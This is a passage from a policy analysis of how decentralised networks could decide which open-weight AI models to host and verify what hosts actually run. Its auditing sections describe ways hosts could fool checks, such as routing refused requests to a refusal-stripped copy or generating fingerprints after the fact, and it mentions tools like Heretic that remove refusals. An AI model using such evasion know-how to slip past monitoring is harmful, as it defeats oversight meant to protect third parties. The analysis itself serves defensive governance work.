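In a token-weighted system, people can buy influence directly. Cosmos' *x/gov*, the specification of a widely used voting module, gives each token one vote. On Gonka, coins alone give no vote, but someone with enough money could gain votes by buying hardware. The voters there are also the people paid to run models, and the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote. Delegation can concentrate power too. After an incident in July 2026, Gonka told hosts to stop delegating to its "guardian" machines, which were also the backup for checking work.

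In Akash Network's *AEP-9* design, an outside "accreditor" signs a list of the machine providers it trusts, and customers specify whose signature they will accept. An evaluator could sign a similar statement about a model, identifying its exact weights and giving the tests, the budget and the highest score. Each host could then decide which evaluators to trust, without a central body to appoint them. However, a host that wanted to serve every model could choose an evaluator that never objects. If developers paid for the reports, strict evaluators would also lose customers.

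A waiting period has to be long enough for someone to finish testing the model. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, so hosts that waited 30 days could have read it before running the model. A vote on Gonka takes 48 hours, or 12 if the proposer pays to expedite it.

Defaults are the easiest rule to introduce. Software from AI Horde censors sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content unless the developer using it changes the settings. Defaults probably work best where operators have no reason to change them, as with volunteers. Chutes' miners, who can rewrite the program that selects their work, would probably remove a safety default that cost them money.

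### What a model card tells a host

Most of these rules require someone to judge a model. The easiest evidence to find is its model card, the description the developer publishes with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific information.

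Those figures make the cards look more useful than they are. The researchers searched for keywords and found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards. A card counted if it mentioned the subject, whether or not the developer ran a test. Many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't explain what the developer tested or how the safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented, as downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained.

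Model cards also tend to leave out a model's history. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and the new model picks up the other's patterns of refusal. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem, because users of the new model can't tell where its safety behaviour came from. A host that learns of a flaw in one model therefore can't work out which others probably share it.

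Only 21.2% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy, so a host may have no developer rules to cite when justifying a refusal. Most of the models had permissive licences, which Chae and colleagues argue leave little legal room for such policies.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover a model's origins, the systems that influenced its training and its behaviour under realistic misuse. This would help hosts a good deal, particularly with derivatives. But the developer would still be writing about its own product, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selective disclosure. A host can reasonably turn down a model because its card is missing or alarming, but a good card is not enough reason to accept a model that might be dangerous.

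### One willing host is enough

Suppose that 100 operators are able to run a dangerous model, and that each independently refuses with probability 95%. The chance that at least one hosts it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If eight operators are able to run a model and each independently refuses with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. To get that chance down to 5% with 100 operators, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.95%, which is more than anyone can expect of 100 separate businesses and hobbyists.

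The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take an action alone, and each must estimate whether it would do good, the member with the most favourable estimate ends up deciding for everyone. This can happen even if they all mean well. They suggested a "principle of conformity", under which a member who alone wants to go ahead gives some weight to the fact that the others held back.

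How much weight a host should give to other hosts' refusal to run a model depends on why they refused. If 99 hosts have tested the model and found it dangerous, a hundredth whose own test found no danger should probably assume that the test missed something. But if the others turned the model down because it was unprofitable, their refusal is no evidence about its safety.

The problem is worse than the calculation suggests because operators are paid to serve customers, and each refusal leaves more customers for those who accept. On Chutes, the first miner to accept can also earn a bounty.

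Sharing one decision across hosts helps much more than improving each host's judgement. If all 100 hosts followed a shared decision that wrongly admitted a dangerous model 5% of the time, the chance of anyone hosting it would be 5%. But a single mistake or bribe would let a dangerous model onto every host.

A model is also easier to keep out if no host can serve it alone. On Petals, a large model needs several machines to hold all its parts. On Gonka, a host earns no weight from a new model until enough others have joined it. If serving the model took at least three willing operators, the chance of it being served would fall from 99.4% to 88% with 100 able operators, and from 34% to 0.6% with eight. So a network is much more likely to keep out a model that few of its members have the hardware to run.

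### How many evaluators should have to object

A network can decide which models to allow without depending on one person. Suppose it asks five independent evaluators to test each model. Each flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. The number of flags required to block a model greatly affects how often the network blocks dangerous models and how often it blocks safe ones.

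| Flags needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

The practical choice is between blocking a model at two flags and blocking it at three. If 50 out of 1,000 candidate models are dangerous, a three-flag rule admits about three of them and wrongly blocks eight safe models. A two-flag rule admits only 0.3 dangerous models on average but wrongly blocks 77 safe ones. It blocks about 27 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops, so it is the better rule if admitting a dangerous model is more than 27 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is surely true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not be true of one that writes convincing spam.

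This assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If all five run the same benchmark and get the same result, the panel performs like one evaluator, catching 80% and wrongly blocking 10% whatever the rule. A less extreme case is more likely. Suppose 10% of dangerous models have an ability that the shared benchmark doesn't cover, so all five evaluators miss them. Each evaluator could still have an overall catch rate of 80%, but a three-flag panel would catch only 89%, and no rule could get above 90%. Adding evaluators wouldn't raise that limit unless they used different tests.

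Fake identities are a more direct attack. If anyone can register as an evaluator, a developer can open several accounts and approve its own model. If two panel members are fake and never object, all three honest evaluators must flag a model to meet a three-flag rule, so the panel catches only 0.8³, or 51%, of dangerous models. With three fake members, the panel catches none, because only two honest evaluators remain.

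A competitor could instead use fake evaluators that always object. With two of them on the panel, one mistaken flag from the three honest members is enough to block a safe model, so the panel blocks 27% of safe models. Under a one-flag rule, a single hostile member can block every model. A network therefore has to know who its evaluators are, even if it doesn't know who its hosts are.

### An admission procedure

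The following procedure combines these parts for an imaginary network. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are only starting points.

1. **Proposal.** Anyone can propose a model by paying a refundable deposit. They give the hash of each file, the model it came from, any changes, and the results of any worst-case evaluation. The network rejects models of unknown origin.
2. **Sorting.** A model skips the panel if it runs on an ordinary laptop, because a refusal to host it would stop hardly anyone. So does a model that scores below a fixed mark in a quick test with its refusals removed. A derivative needs only a short check if its changes stay within the limits of its parent's worst-case test.
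3. **Waiting.** For all other models, hosts wait at least 30 days after the weights become public. There is no expedited vote.
4. **Testing.** The network draws five evaluators by lot from about 20 known organisations, no two with the same owner or main funder. It pays them from a common fund, so the developer neither chooses nor pays them. Each uses at least one private test. They can flag a model only for harms on a short published list, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
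5. **Decision.** The network admits a model with no flags or one flag, and refuses a model with three or more. If there are two, five different evaluators test it, and the network refuses it if at least two of them object.
6. **Serving.** The standard software serves only admitted files. A host can decline any model without losing income or votes.
7. **Appeal.** The evaluators publish their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The proposer can ask for a new panel after six months, or sooner with new evidence.

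With the error rates above, the procedure blocks 99.3% of dangerous models, about as many as a two-flag rule, but the second panel in step 5 reduces the share of safe models wrongly blocked from 8.1% to 1.5%. It also delays the 7.3% of safe models that receive exactly two flags. The second panel doesn't help if all the evaluators share a blind spot, which is why they need private tests.

An approval has to lapse if the evidence behind it does. The network would use these triggers:

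| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new derivative or new agent software clearly exceeds the panel's highest score | Re-test the affected ability within 30 days |
| Two evaluators report credible evidence of serious harm | Suspend the model for 14 days. The suspension ends unless a new panel confirms it |
| An evaluator turns out to have taken money from the developer | Discard its report and appoint a replacement |
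| A host is serving files that don't match the approved hash | Stop sending that host requests for the model |
| A year has passed since the last test | Repeat the main tests with current tools |

The pool of evaluators is the easiest part to capture. If the hosts vote on its members, they can fill it with lenient ones. The network could require a two-thirds majority and a six-month delay for any change to the pool, which would at least give people time to notice. It may also be hard to find 20 organisations with the skills and money to do the work.

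Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, so under this procedure hosts could have started serving the model on 24 September at the earliest. The panel would have had to produce its own safety results, since the model card has none. If the panel had admitted the model, the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI produced in October would have triggered a re-test. If it had refused, customers could have gone to Chutes or used a copy that someone had already downloaded, so one network's refusal would have made little difference unless others did the same.

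### The case against any gate

Some people want a hosting network to be censorship-resistant, meaning that nobody can stop a willing host from serving a willing user. Their best argument is that whoever controls the gate later might misuse it. A system that can remove a model for helping with weapons can just as easily remove one for discussing a banned religion or a government's crimes. If a network has no way to remove models, its members can't be forced to do so. Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* (2022) warns that some governments may coerce cloud companies into removing content or limiting certain groups' access, and that the public has little insight into how such decisions are made. Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation* adds that when a few companies host much of the internet, their policies can make them its gatekeepers.

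Mistaken refusals also harm people. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that safeguards can obstruct defenders, though it accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Its example is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which closed models refused to analyse the attacker's logs. Hugging Face had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 itself, but a victim without such hardware would have needed a host. A gate that excluded GLM-5.2 could have left that victim with no model to analyse the logs.

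The best argument for a gate is that a host can refuse to run a model without silencing anyone, since the weights remain public and the host only withholds its hardware. Many would-be attackers lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves. The people they might attack have no part in the agreement between user and host, so the consent of those two isn't enough to justify running the model.

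Existing networks aren't neutral about which models they run. Chutes plans to drop models that don't make enough money, and Gonka's hosts vote models in and out. If a network can remove a model for being unprofitable, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be able to remove one that helps people hack into hospitals. Gonka also penalises hosts that decline to run a model, which limits their freedom. People who disagree about whether networks should exclude models could still agree that hosts should be able to decline one without penalty.

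Refusing to host a small model usually has little effect, because people can download the weights and run it themselves. Opponents often call gates pointless for this reason, but it also means that the refusal censors little. Many people lack the hardware to run the largest models, so refusing to host one can prevent some misuse but can also cut off legitimate users. A gate is therefore most useful for the same models where its abuse would do the most damage.

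One compromise is to have several lists with separate maintainers and let each host choose one, which is close to what Sokhansanj calls "polycentric governance". A government would have to pressure all the maintainers, and a harmless model would disappear only if every maintainer rejected it. But the single-dissenter problem returns on a smaller scale. If five maintainers each independently reject a dangerous model 95% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 23%, compared with 99.4% for 100 hosts deciding separately and 5% for a single list.

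For hacking tools, 23% may be acceptable in exchange for protection against political control, especially since defenders can use the same tools. But 23% is too high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. For such models, a single list limited to that harm seems worth the risk of abuse.

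## Checking which model an operator is running

A list of approved models works only if hosts serve the models they claim to serve. A host that advertises gpt-oss-120b has reasons to run something else, because the smaller gpt-oss-20b costs less to run and a copy with refusals removed may attract more customers. On a network such as Chutes, hosts are also anonymous.

Most research on this problem aims to protect customers from hosts that give them less than they paid for. A safety gate can't rely on customers to report violations, because a customer who wants a model without refusals won't complain about getting one. The network or an outside auditor has to check which model is running.

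### Four separate claims

A host that says it runs an approved model safely is making four claims:

1. The machine holds the approved weights.
2. The output came from those weights.
3. The required filters were on.
4. The customer's use was lawful.

A host can store the approved model file but answer requests with a different model. It can also run the approved model with the filters off. Even when the model is properly filtered, a customer can get an exploit from it and use it on someone else's network.

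| Method | Approved weights | Output came from them | Filters on | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Yes, for the file checked | No | No | No |
| Statistical test of outputs | Indirectly | Probably, for prompts like those tested | Only if the auditor sends requests that the filters should block | No |
| Activation fingerprint | Yes, apart from slight changes | Partly | Detects a changed hidden prompt, but not a missing outside filter | No |
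| Attestation | Yes, if the signed evidence covers the weights | Yes, if the attested software sends the output | Yes, if the evidence covers the filters | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Only if the proof covers the filters | No |

None of these methods can show that a use was lawful. Whether a use of exploit code is lawful depends on who runs it and whether the target's owner agreed, so the evidence has to come from customer records, contracts and investigations.

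### File hashes

Hashing is the check that takes the least effort. A developer publishes a hash of each weight file, and the host computes the hash of its own copy and compares the two. This should take a few minutes at most for the 60.8 GiB of gpt-oss-120b. With a standard function such as SHA-256, the chance that two different files match by accident is negligible.

Hash checks also flag harmless copies of a model. The 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face would each need their own entry on an approved list, even if they behaved almost identically.

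A dishonest host can also report the published hash without having the file. An auditor can prevent this by choosing a random number and asking for the hash of the file with that number attached. The host then needs a real copy to answer, but it could keep that copy on disk and serve another model.

### Comparing outputs

An auditor with no access to the operator's machine can compare its answers with those of the model the operator claims to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The auditor runs 25 prompts about ten times each on the published weights, and does the same through the operator's service. A model's output is partly random, so the test compares the two sets of completions as a whole.

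It counts how often two completions of the same prompt have the same token in the same position:

distance = (agreement within the reference set) + (agreement within the host's set) − 2 × (agreement between the sets)

If both sets come from one model, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose instead that reference completions agree with each other at 10% of positions, the host's agree at 12%, and mixed pairs agree at 8%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.06. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor shuffles the completions between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least that large, the test flags the host.

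In simulations with this 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. In a harder setting that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass, even when the training was on code and the test used Wikipedia text. This suggests that harmless prompts might expose a copy with its refusals removed, though Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

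They then audited 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models in summer 2024. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure and Together AI passed all of them. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

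A flag doesn't reveal the cause. The host may have compressed the model, set the sampling wrongly or swapped in a different one. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. Nothing in the audit suggests that any of them had removed safeguards.

False alarms also matter more in a large network. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hosts are cheating, and an auditor tests all 1,000 with a detection rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test flags about 15 cheating hosts and 49 honest ones. If the first false alarms were due to chance, a second test of the flagged hosts would flag about 12 cheating hosts and two or three honest ones. But an honest host with an unusual but harmless set-up would probably fail both tests.

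### Hosts that try to pass

These detection rates apply to hosts that aren't trying to fool the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses four ways a host could fool it. A host can quantize the model, mix in another model at random, recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or limit the information it returns.

Sending only some requests to another model is particularly hard to detect with the distance above. If a host sends a share r of its requests to another model, the expected distance is r² times its value under a full swap, so swapping 10% of requests produces a hundredth of the distance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial swaps by relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its method is designed to identify the substitute model and estimate the share of requests sent to it. The main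 benchmark covers 16 models from ten families.

Selective substitution would be worse than random mixing. A host could use the approved model for everything except the requests that model refuses, and send those to a copy without refusals. An auditor who asked only for continuations of Wikipedia articles would not detect this. Audits for a safety gate therefore need to include requests that the approved model should refuse, sent from accounts that the host can't recognise.

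Such requests also test the filters. If a filter misses 1% of forbidden requests, its chance of blocking 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 blocks in a row are good evidence that the filter misses less than about 1% of similar requests, but they can't show that it was on for other customers.

Later audits have found discrepancies too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide official models, using Gao and colleagues' test and LLMmap, a tool that identifies models by characteristic differences in their answers. One provider's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing doesn't guarantee that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the questions asked. Open-weight hosts are easier to audit than services offering closed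 models like these, because anyone with the hardware can run the original model for comparison.

### Activation fingerprints

A host can instead supply evidence from the model's computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token.

For every 32 new tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations from the final layer and encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes. Storing all the final-layer activations for those tokens would take about 262 KB for an 8-billion-parameter model. The method uses the largest values because different GPUs round numbers differently, and rounding affects small values most.

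A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting numbers with the operator's. Computers store each of these numbers as an exponent, which gives the scale, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

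| What the host did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, the method made no mistakes in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing the errors in some of the same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it seems. Most of the researchers work for Prime Intellect, which has used the method in its decentralised training.

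Verification is fast because the verifier can process the whole answer at once, while the host had to generate it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted machines, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. Verifiers can reduce computing time further by checking a random sample of answers. Checking 1% would take as little as 0.01% of the original computing time, and a host that cheated on 500 answers would have a 99.3% chance of having at least one of them checked. A network could then make the host forfeit a deposit (see the next section).

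Several kinds of cheating can still go undetected. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a different model, and that the margin for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit computation is small. A host can also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the approved model over the text to produce valid fingerprints. The host could presumably do the same with a copy of the approved model that has had its refusals removed.

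*INTELLECT-2* adds a separate check on how the operator's machine sampled its tokens. This check might catch a harmful answer, because a model that normally refuses would have been very unlikely to write it. The verifier also needs the prompt, so checking real traffic means reading customers' text. An auditor can avoid this by sending its own prompts, as long as the host can't distinguish them from customers' prompts.

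### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation relies on trusted execution environments, the sealed areas of a processor described earlier. It usually works in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. According to Cohere, which offers this kind of hosting, the measurements cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference software and the GPU's firmware and driver.
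2. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs it together with the measurements and an encryption key created inside the sealed area.
3. The customer, or a service acting for them, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurements match the expected software.
4. The customer encrypts the prompt with that key, so only the attested software can read it.

Attestation proves which software is running, but the same software could load many different models, so the evidence also has to cover the weights. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes fixing the SHA-256 hash of the weights in the secure system's configuration. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* describes the company's own tool, which produces verification hashes for each token, tied to the exact name and revision of a model on Hugging Face. Chutes claims this makes it infeasible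 to pass off a weaker or unapproved model.

Someone also has to check the evidence. Chutes' *Private inference* warns customers not to describe a response as attested just because their software could read it; they must also have validated the signatures. A "secure" label in a catalogue is therefore weak evidence unless someone has validated them. A customer who is happy with an altered model has no reason to check, so the network should refuse to send requests to a machine that hasn't passed the check.

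Sealed hardware is slower. Chutes' *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute* reports that on machines without NVLink, a fast connection between Nvidia GPUs, splitting a model across several GPUs is too slow to be usable. This would rule out many cheaper machines for the largest models. Agar, in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, says Chutes has moved all its active applications to sealed hardware and had to cut its public catalogue to do so.

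An attestation has no false-alarm rate like that of a statistical test. It fails if the approved software has a flaw, or if an attacker gets a signing key and forges the evidence. Miners keep the machines in their own buildings, so they have more opportunity to attack the hardware than a cloud customer does. Occasional output tests are still worthwhile because they don't depend on the chip.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

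With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier would not need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The model's owner first publishes a "commitment", a short value that identifies the exact weights. The host then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave this output for this input. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the prompt. The method can also hide the weights, which is unnecessary for a model anyone can download.

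The obstacle is the time needed to generate a proof. Based on Ong and colleagues' figures, the 2024 system zkLLM takes about 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about three weeks. Ong and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and newer systems may be faster, but the time would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before a host could use such proofs for ordinary requests.

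### Tracing an unfamiliar model

All these methods compare a model with one that the auditor already has in mind. But a host may offer an unknown model without saying where it came from. The auditor can then use watermarks or heritage inference to find out whether it derives from a known model. A watermark is a signal the developer adds deliberately. Heritage inference looks for similarities between models that nobody planned.

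Gao and colleagues' test cases included a common type of text watermark. Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups and makes the model favour one of them. Someone who knows the rule can check for the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. If the groups are equal in size, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain 100 favoured tokens, give or take seven. A count of 130 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

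Some watermarks are added by the program that picks the tokens, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. To mark the weights instead, a developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The mark may survive light fine-tuning, but longer training or merging the model with another can weaken or erase it. Someone who suspects a mark can also train the model specifically to try to remove it.

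Heritage inference is most reliable when the investigator has the weights of both models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to the original's, whereas models trained separately from scratch lack this similarity. A dishonest maker can hide the resemblance by reordering the units within each layer, which changes the file but not the model's behaviour, so the comparison has to allow for reordering. Heavy retraining weakens the similarity. If someone trains a new model on another model's outputs, the "hidden heritage" case that Chae and colleagues describe, the weights may show no connection.

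The remaining evidence is the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues measured the behavioural distances between 13 models, those from the same family were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were not close, so models from the same developer don't always behave alike. Behaviour can suggest where a model came from, but a similar style might also come from similar training data.

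For a host, a match is useful mainly for identifying the original model's worst-case test. It doesn't show what the maker changed or whether that test covered the change. Casper and colleagues list provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models. They note that these models are often modified in many stages across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Until tracing improves, failure to find a match should count at the gate as only weak evidence that the model is new.

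### Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI while people are using it: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates how ready each one is on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already sells the underlying technology | 15 | Customer identification, output filters, rate limits |
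| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Attestation from secure hardware |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, a signed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | Only a concept | 1 | Monitoring the energy used by each request |

The figure of 15 is less encouraging than it sounds because "deployable" means only that a commercial product exists, even if it can't withstand a determined attacker or give an outsider reliable evidence. For instance, Ansari counts reporting of capability evaluations as deployable, although no provider cryptographically signs the results.

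Ansari then rates each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Deployers are the parties that serve the model, including hosts. Against a low-capability user, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate. Against a deployer with a state's resources, 17 are inadequate and three are partial: attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. The main reason is that such a deployer can run its own servers, which avoids the filters and logs of commercial platforms.

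With open weights, even a hobbyist can do that. Ansari's evidence comes from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and, as Ansari notes, doesn't cover self-hosted open-weight models. This limitation also affects the rating for attestation. Ansari rates it "near-term" because none of the four companies offered it through their inference APIs in May 2026, but Chutes, Tinfoil and Cohere already sell services built on it.

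The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The weighted kappa of 0.74 is usually considered substantial agreement, but with so few ratings, changing one would move it by about 0.13, and the unweighted kappa is only 0.53. Nobody re-rated the adversary scores, and at least one looks odd. Attestation is rated adequate against a fine-tuner of medium capability but only partial against a weaker one, who should be easier to stop. Ansari's general finding that tools which depend on the host's cooperation fail without it is more convincing than any individual score.

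### When the host can't read the prompts

Attestation is the most practical way to prove which model an anonymous host is running, but the hardware that provides it also hides what customers are doing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that debugging tools are disabled inside the sealed area, so nobody can monitor or alter execution. Cohere's *Security Model* aims to hide prompts and responses from every company involved, including Cohere.

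Suppose a network has admitted GLM-5.3, and a customer spends a week using it to develop exploits against hospital software. The attestation is valid throughout, so the network knows that the approved weights produced every answer, but it can't see what the customer asked for. According to Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute*, with end-to-end encryption the platform's application layer gets only encrypted text and a usage summary for billing. A week of exploit development might look much like a week of ordinary programming in that summary.

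The amount of oversight lost by hiding prompts depends on who could read them before. Anonymous miners were poor monitors because they had no duty to report anything, and they could have stolen the data, so hiding prompts from them probably improves security overall. A commercial host with a safety team loses much more oversight. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, which its staff can examine after a complaint.

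One compromise is to put a filter inside the sealed area and include it in the attestation. Customers could inspect the filter before sending anything, and the attestation would show the network that it was on. The filter could block a request and report only which account triggered which rule. A model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard could do this. Chutes already describes enforcing rules on miners' machines, using software that restricts outgoing network connections.

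Nobody can read the flagged requests to find out which are dangerous. Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suspending an account after one flag would therefore mostly punish innocent people. Repeated flags are better evidence, since a customer who sends 200 harmless requests should trigger only 0.2 flags on average. If 20 of the 200 are flagged, chance is an unlikely explanation, though the customer could be a security researcher. An attacker could also spread requests over many accounts, which is easy if the network doesn't check identities.

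The network could let a reviewer decrypt flagged requests, as long as customers knew this in advance. That would catch more misuse, but it would also create a way into the data that a thief or a government might use. A clinic with patient records might reasonably refuse the service.

Confidential hosting hides prompts from staff, so it needs a stricter gate than hosting with human oversight. If a network would admit a model only because staff could watch for misuse, it shouldn't serve that model in sealed hardware unless a filter inside the hardware has passed adversarial testing. If a model's worst-case score is well below the limit, hiding the prompts adds little risk and greatly benefits customers with sensitive data.

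## Enforcing a refusal to host

A network that refuses a model still has to stop operators from serving it. Many people think this is impossible once the weights are public. Delphi Digital (2026), a crypto research firm, calls decentralised hosting "inevitable". In June, its analyst imagined a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-6, that the US government tries to ban in October. Cloud providers, request routers and finally Hugging Face comply, but thousands of copies are already in circulation, and networks with no central authority serve them. The analyst discloses holding tokens in some of the projects described, but much of the reasoning is sound.

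### Copies, willing operators and exclusion

The argument has three premises: copies of the weights persist, at least one operator is willing to serve them, and nobody can exclude that operator.

Copies of a popular model will almost certainly survive if a repository deletes it. People downloaded GLM-5.3 tens of thousands of times within days of its release, and nobody can take those files back. But someone who has a copy doesn't necessarily run it as a service for others, and an obscure model may be hard to find after a repository deletes it.

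Willing operators are easy to find too. If 100 able hosts each refuse 95% of the time, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one accepts, as calculated earlier. Some operators advertise. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it. Venice.ai also sells a version of GLM 4.7 Flash made with Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals with one command. Willing operators may be harder to find for models that few have the hardware to run.

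The claim that nobody can exclude a willing operator is the weakest of the three, because most hosts depend on other businesses for customers, payments or machines. Chutes gets customers through OpenRouter. Darkbloom, which rents out idle Macs, sends requests through a coordinator and uses the payment company Stripe. Delphi Digital itself warns that many projects call themselves decentralised because they have a token, even though their product is centralised. A few hosts are harder to exclude, such as MeshLLM, which has no central servers and no token.

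Even if all three premises hold, they show only that somebody can still use the model, not how many people will, how quickly or with how much effort. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model that every router offers, but 9,500 of them give up when refusals leave only a slow network that takes a day to set up. Enforcement would then have prevented 95% of the misuse. That would be a great success against fraud or fake nude images, where harm grows with the number of users, but it might be worth little against biological weapons, because the 500 who persist are probably the most determined and one may be enough.

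Some evidence suggests that ease of access affects use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue of ready-to-run models matured. The supply of uncensored models rose later, from about 89 new original models a month to 338 after Heretic appeared in November. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. This is only a correlation, and models were improving over the same period, but it suggests that removing a convenient source would reduce use.

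### Deposits, lost pay and exclusion

A network can punish its own members by excluding them, withholding their pay or taking a deposit. Suppose a host gains $1 by serving a forbidden model on one job, and the network detects 1% of such jobs. A host that it catches loses the $1 and a deposit of D dollars. The average profit from cheating is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × D

which is negative only if D is more than $99. In general, the deposit must exceed g(1 − p)/p, where g is the gain and p the chance of detection. If the network detects 10% of forbidden jobs instead of 1%, a deposit of just over $9 is enough.

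The formula assumes that the network can take back the gain. A host that can withdraw $1,000 from forbidden jobs before the first check finishes will accept forfeiting $99, so the network has to hold earnings until it has finished checking. According to Delphi Digital, the Dolphin network makes operators build up a forfeitable bond before they can withdraw what they earn. Dolphin's team also makes a well-known family of uncensored models, so the same penalties that could keep a dangerous model off a network can also make hosts serve an uncensored one faithfully.

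Large deposits also make the network's mistakes more expensive for honest hosts. If checks wrongly flag one honest job in 1,000, an honest host with a $99 deposit loses about 10 cents per job on average, which is probably more than the profit on a small request. Running a second check before taking a deposit would reduce this cost.

Someone also has to be willing to check. In some designs anyone can challenge an output, but Delphi Digital notes that nobody will do so if checking costs more than the reward for catching a violation. Suppose one job in 10,000 is forbidden and a check costs one cent. Finding a forbidden job then costs about $100, so a challenger who received the whole $99 deposit would still lose money. As deposits deter more cheating, forbidden jobs become rarer and looking for them becomes less profitable. The network therefore has to pay for random checks whether or not they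 find anything.

Excluding a host penalizes it only by what it must do to rejoin. If the network doesn't check identities, the host must create a new cryptographic key, pay a new deposit and spend some time rebuilding its score.

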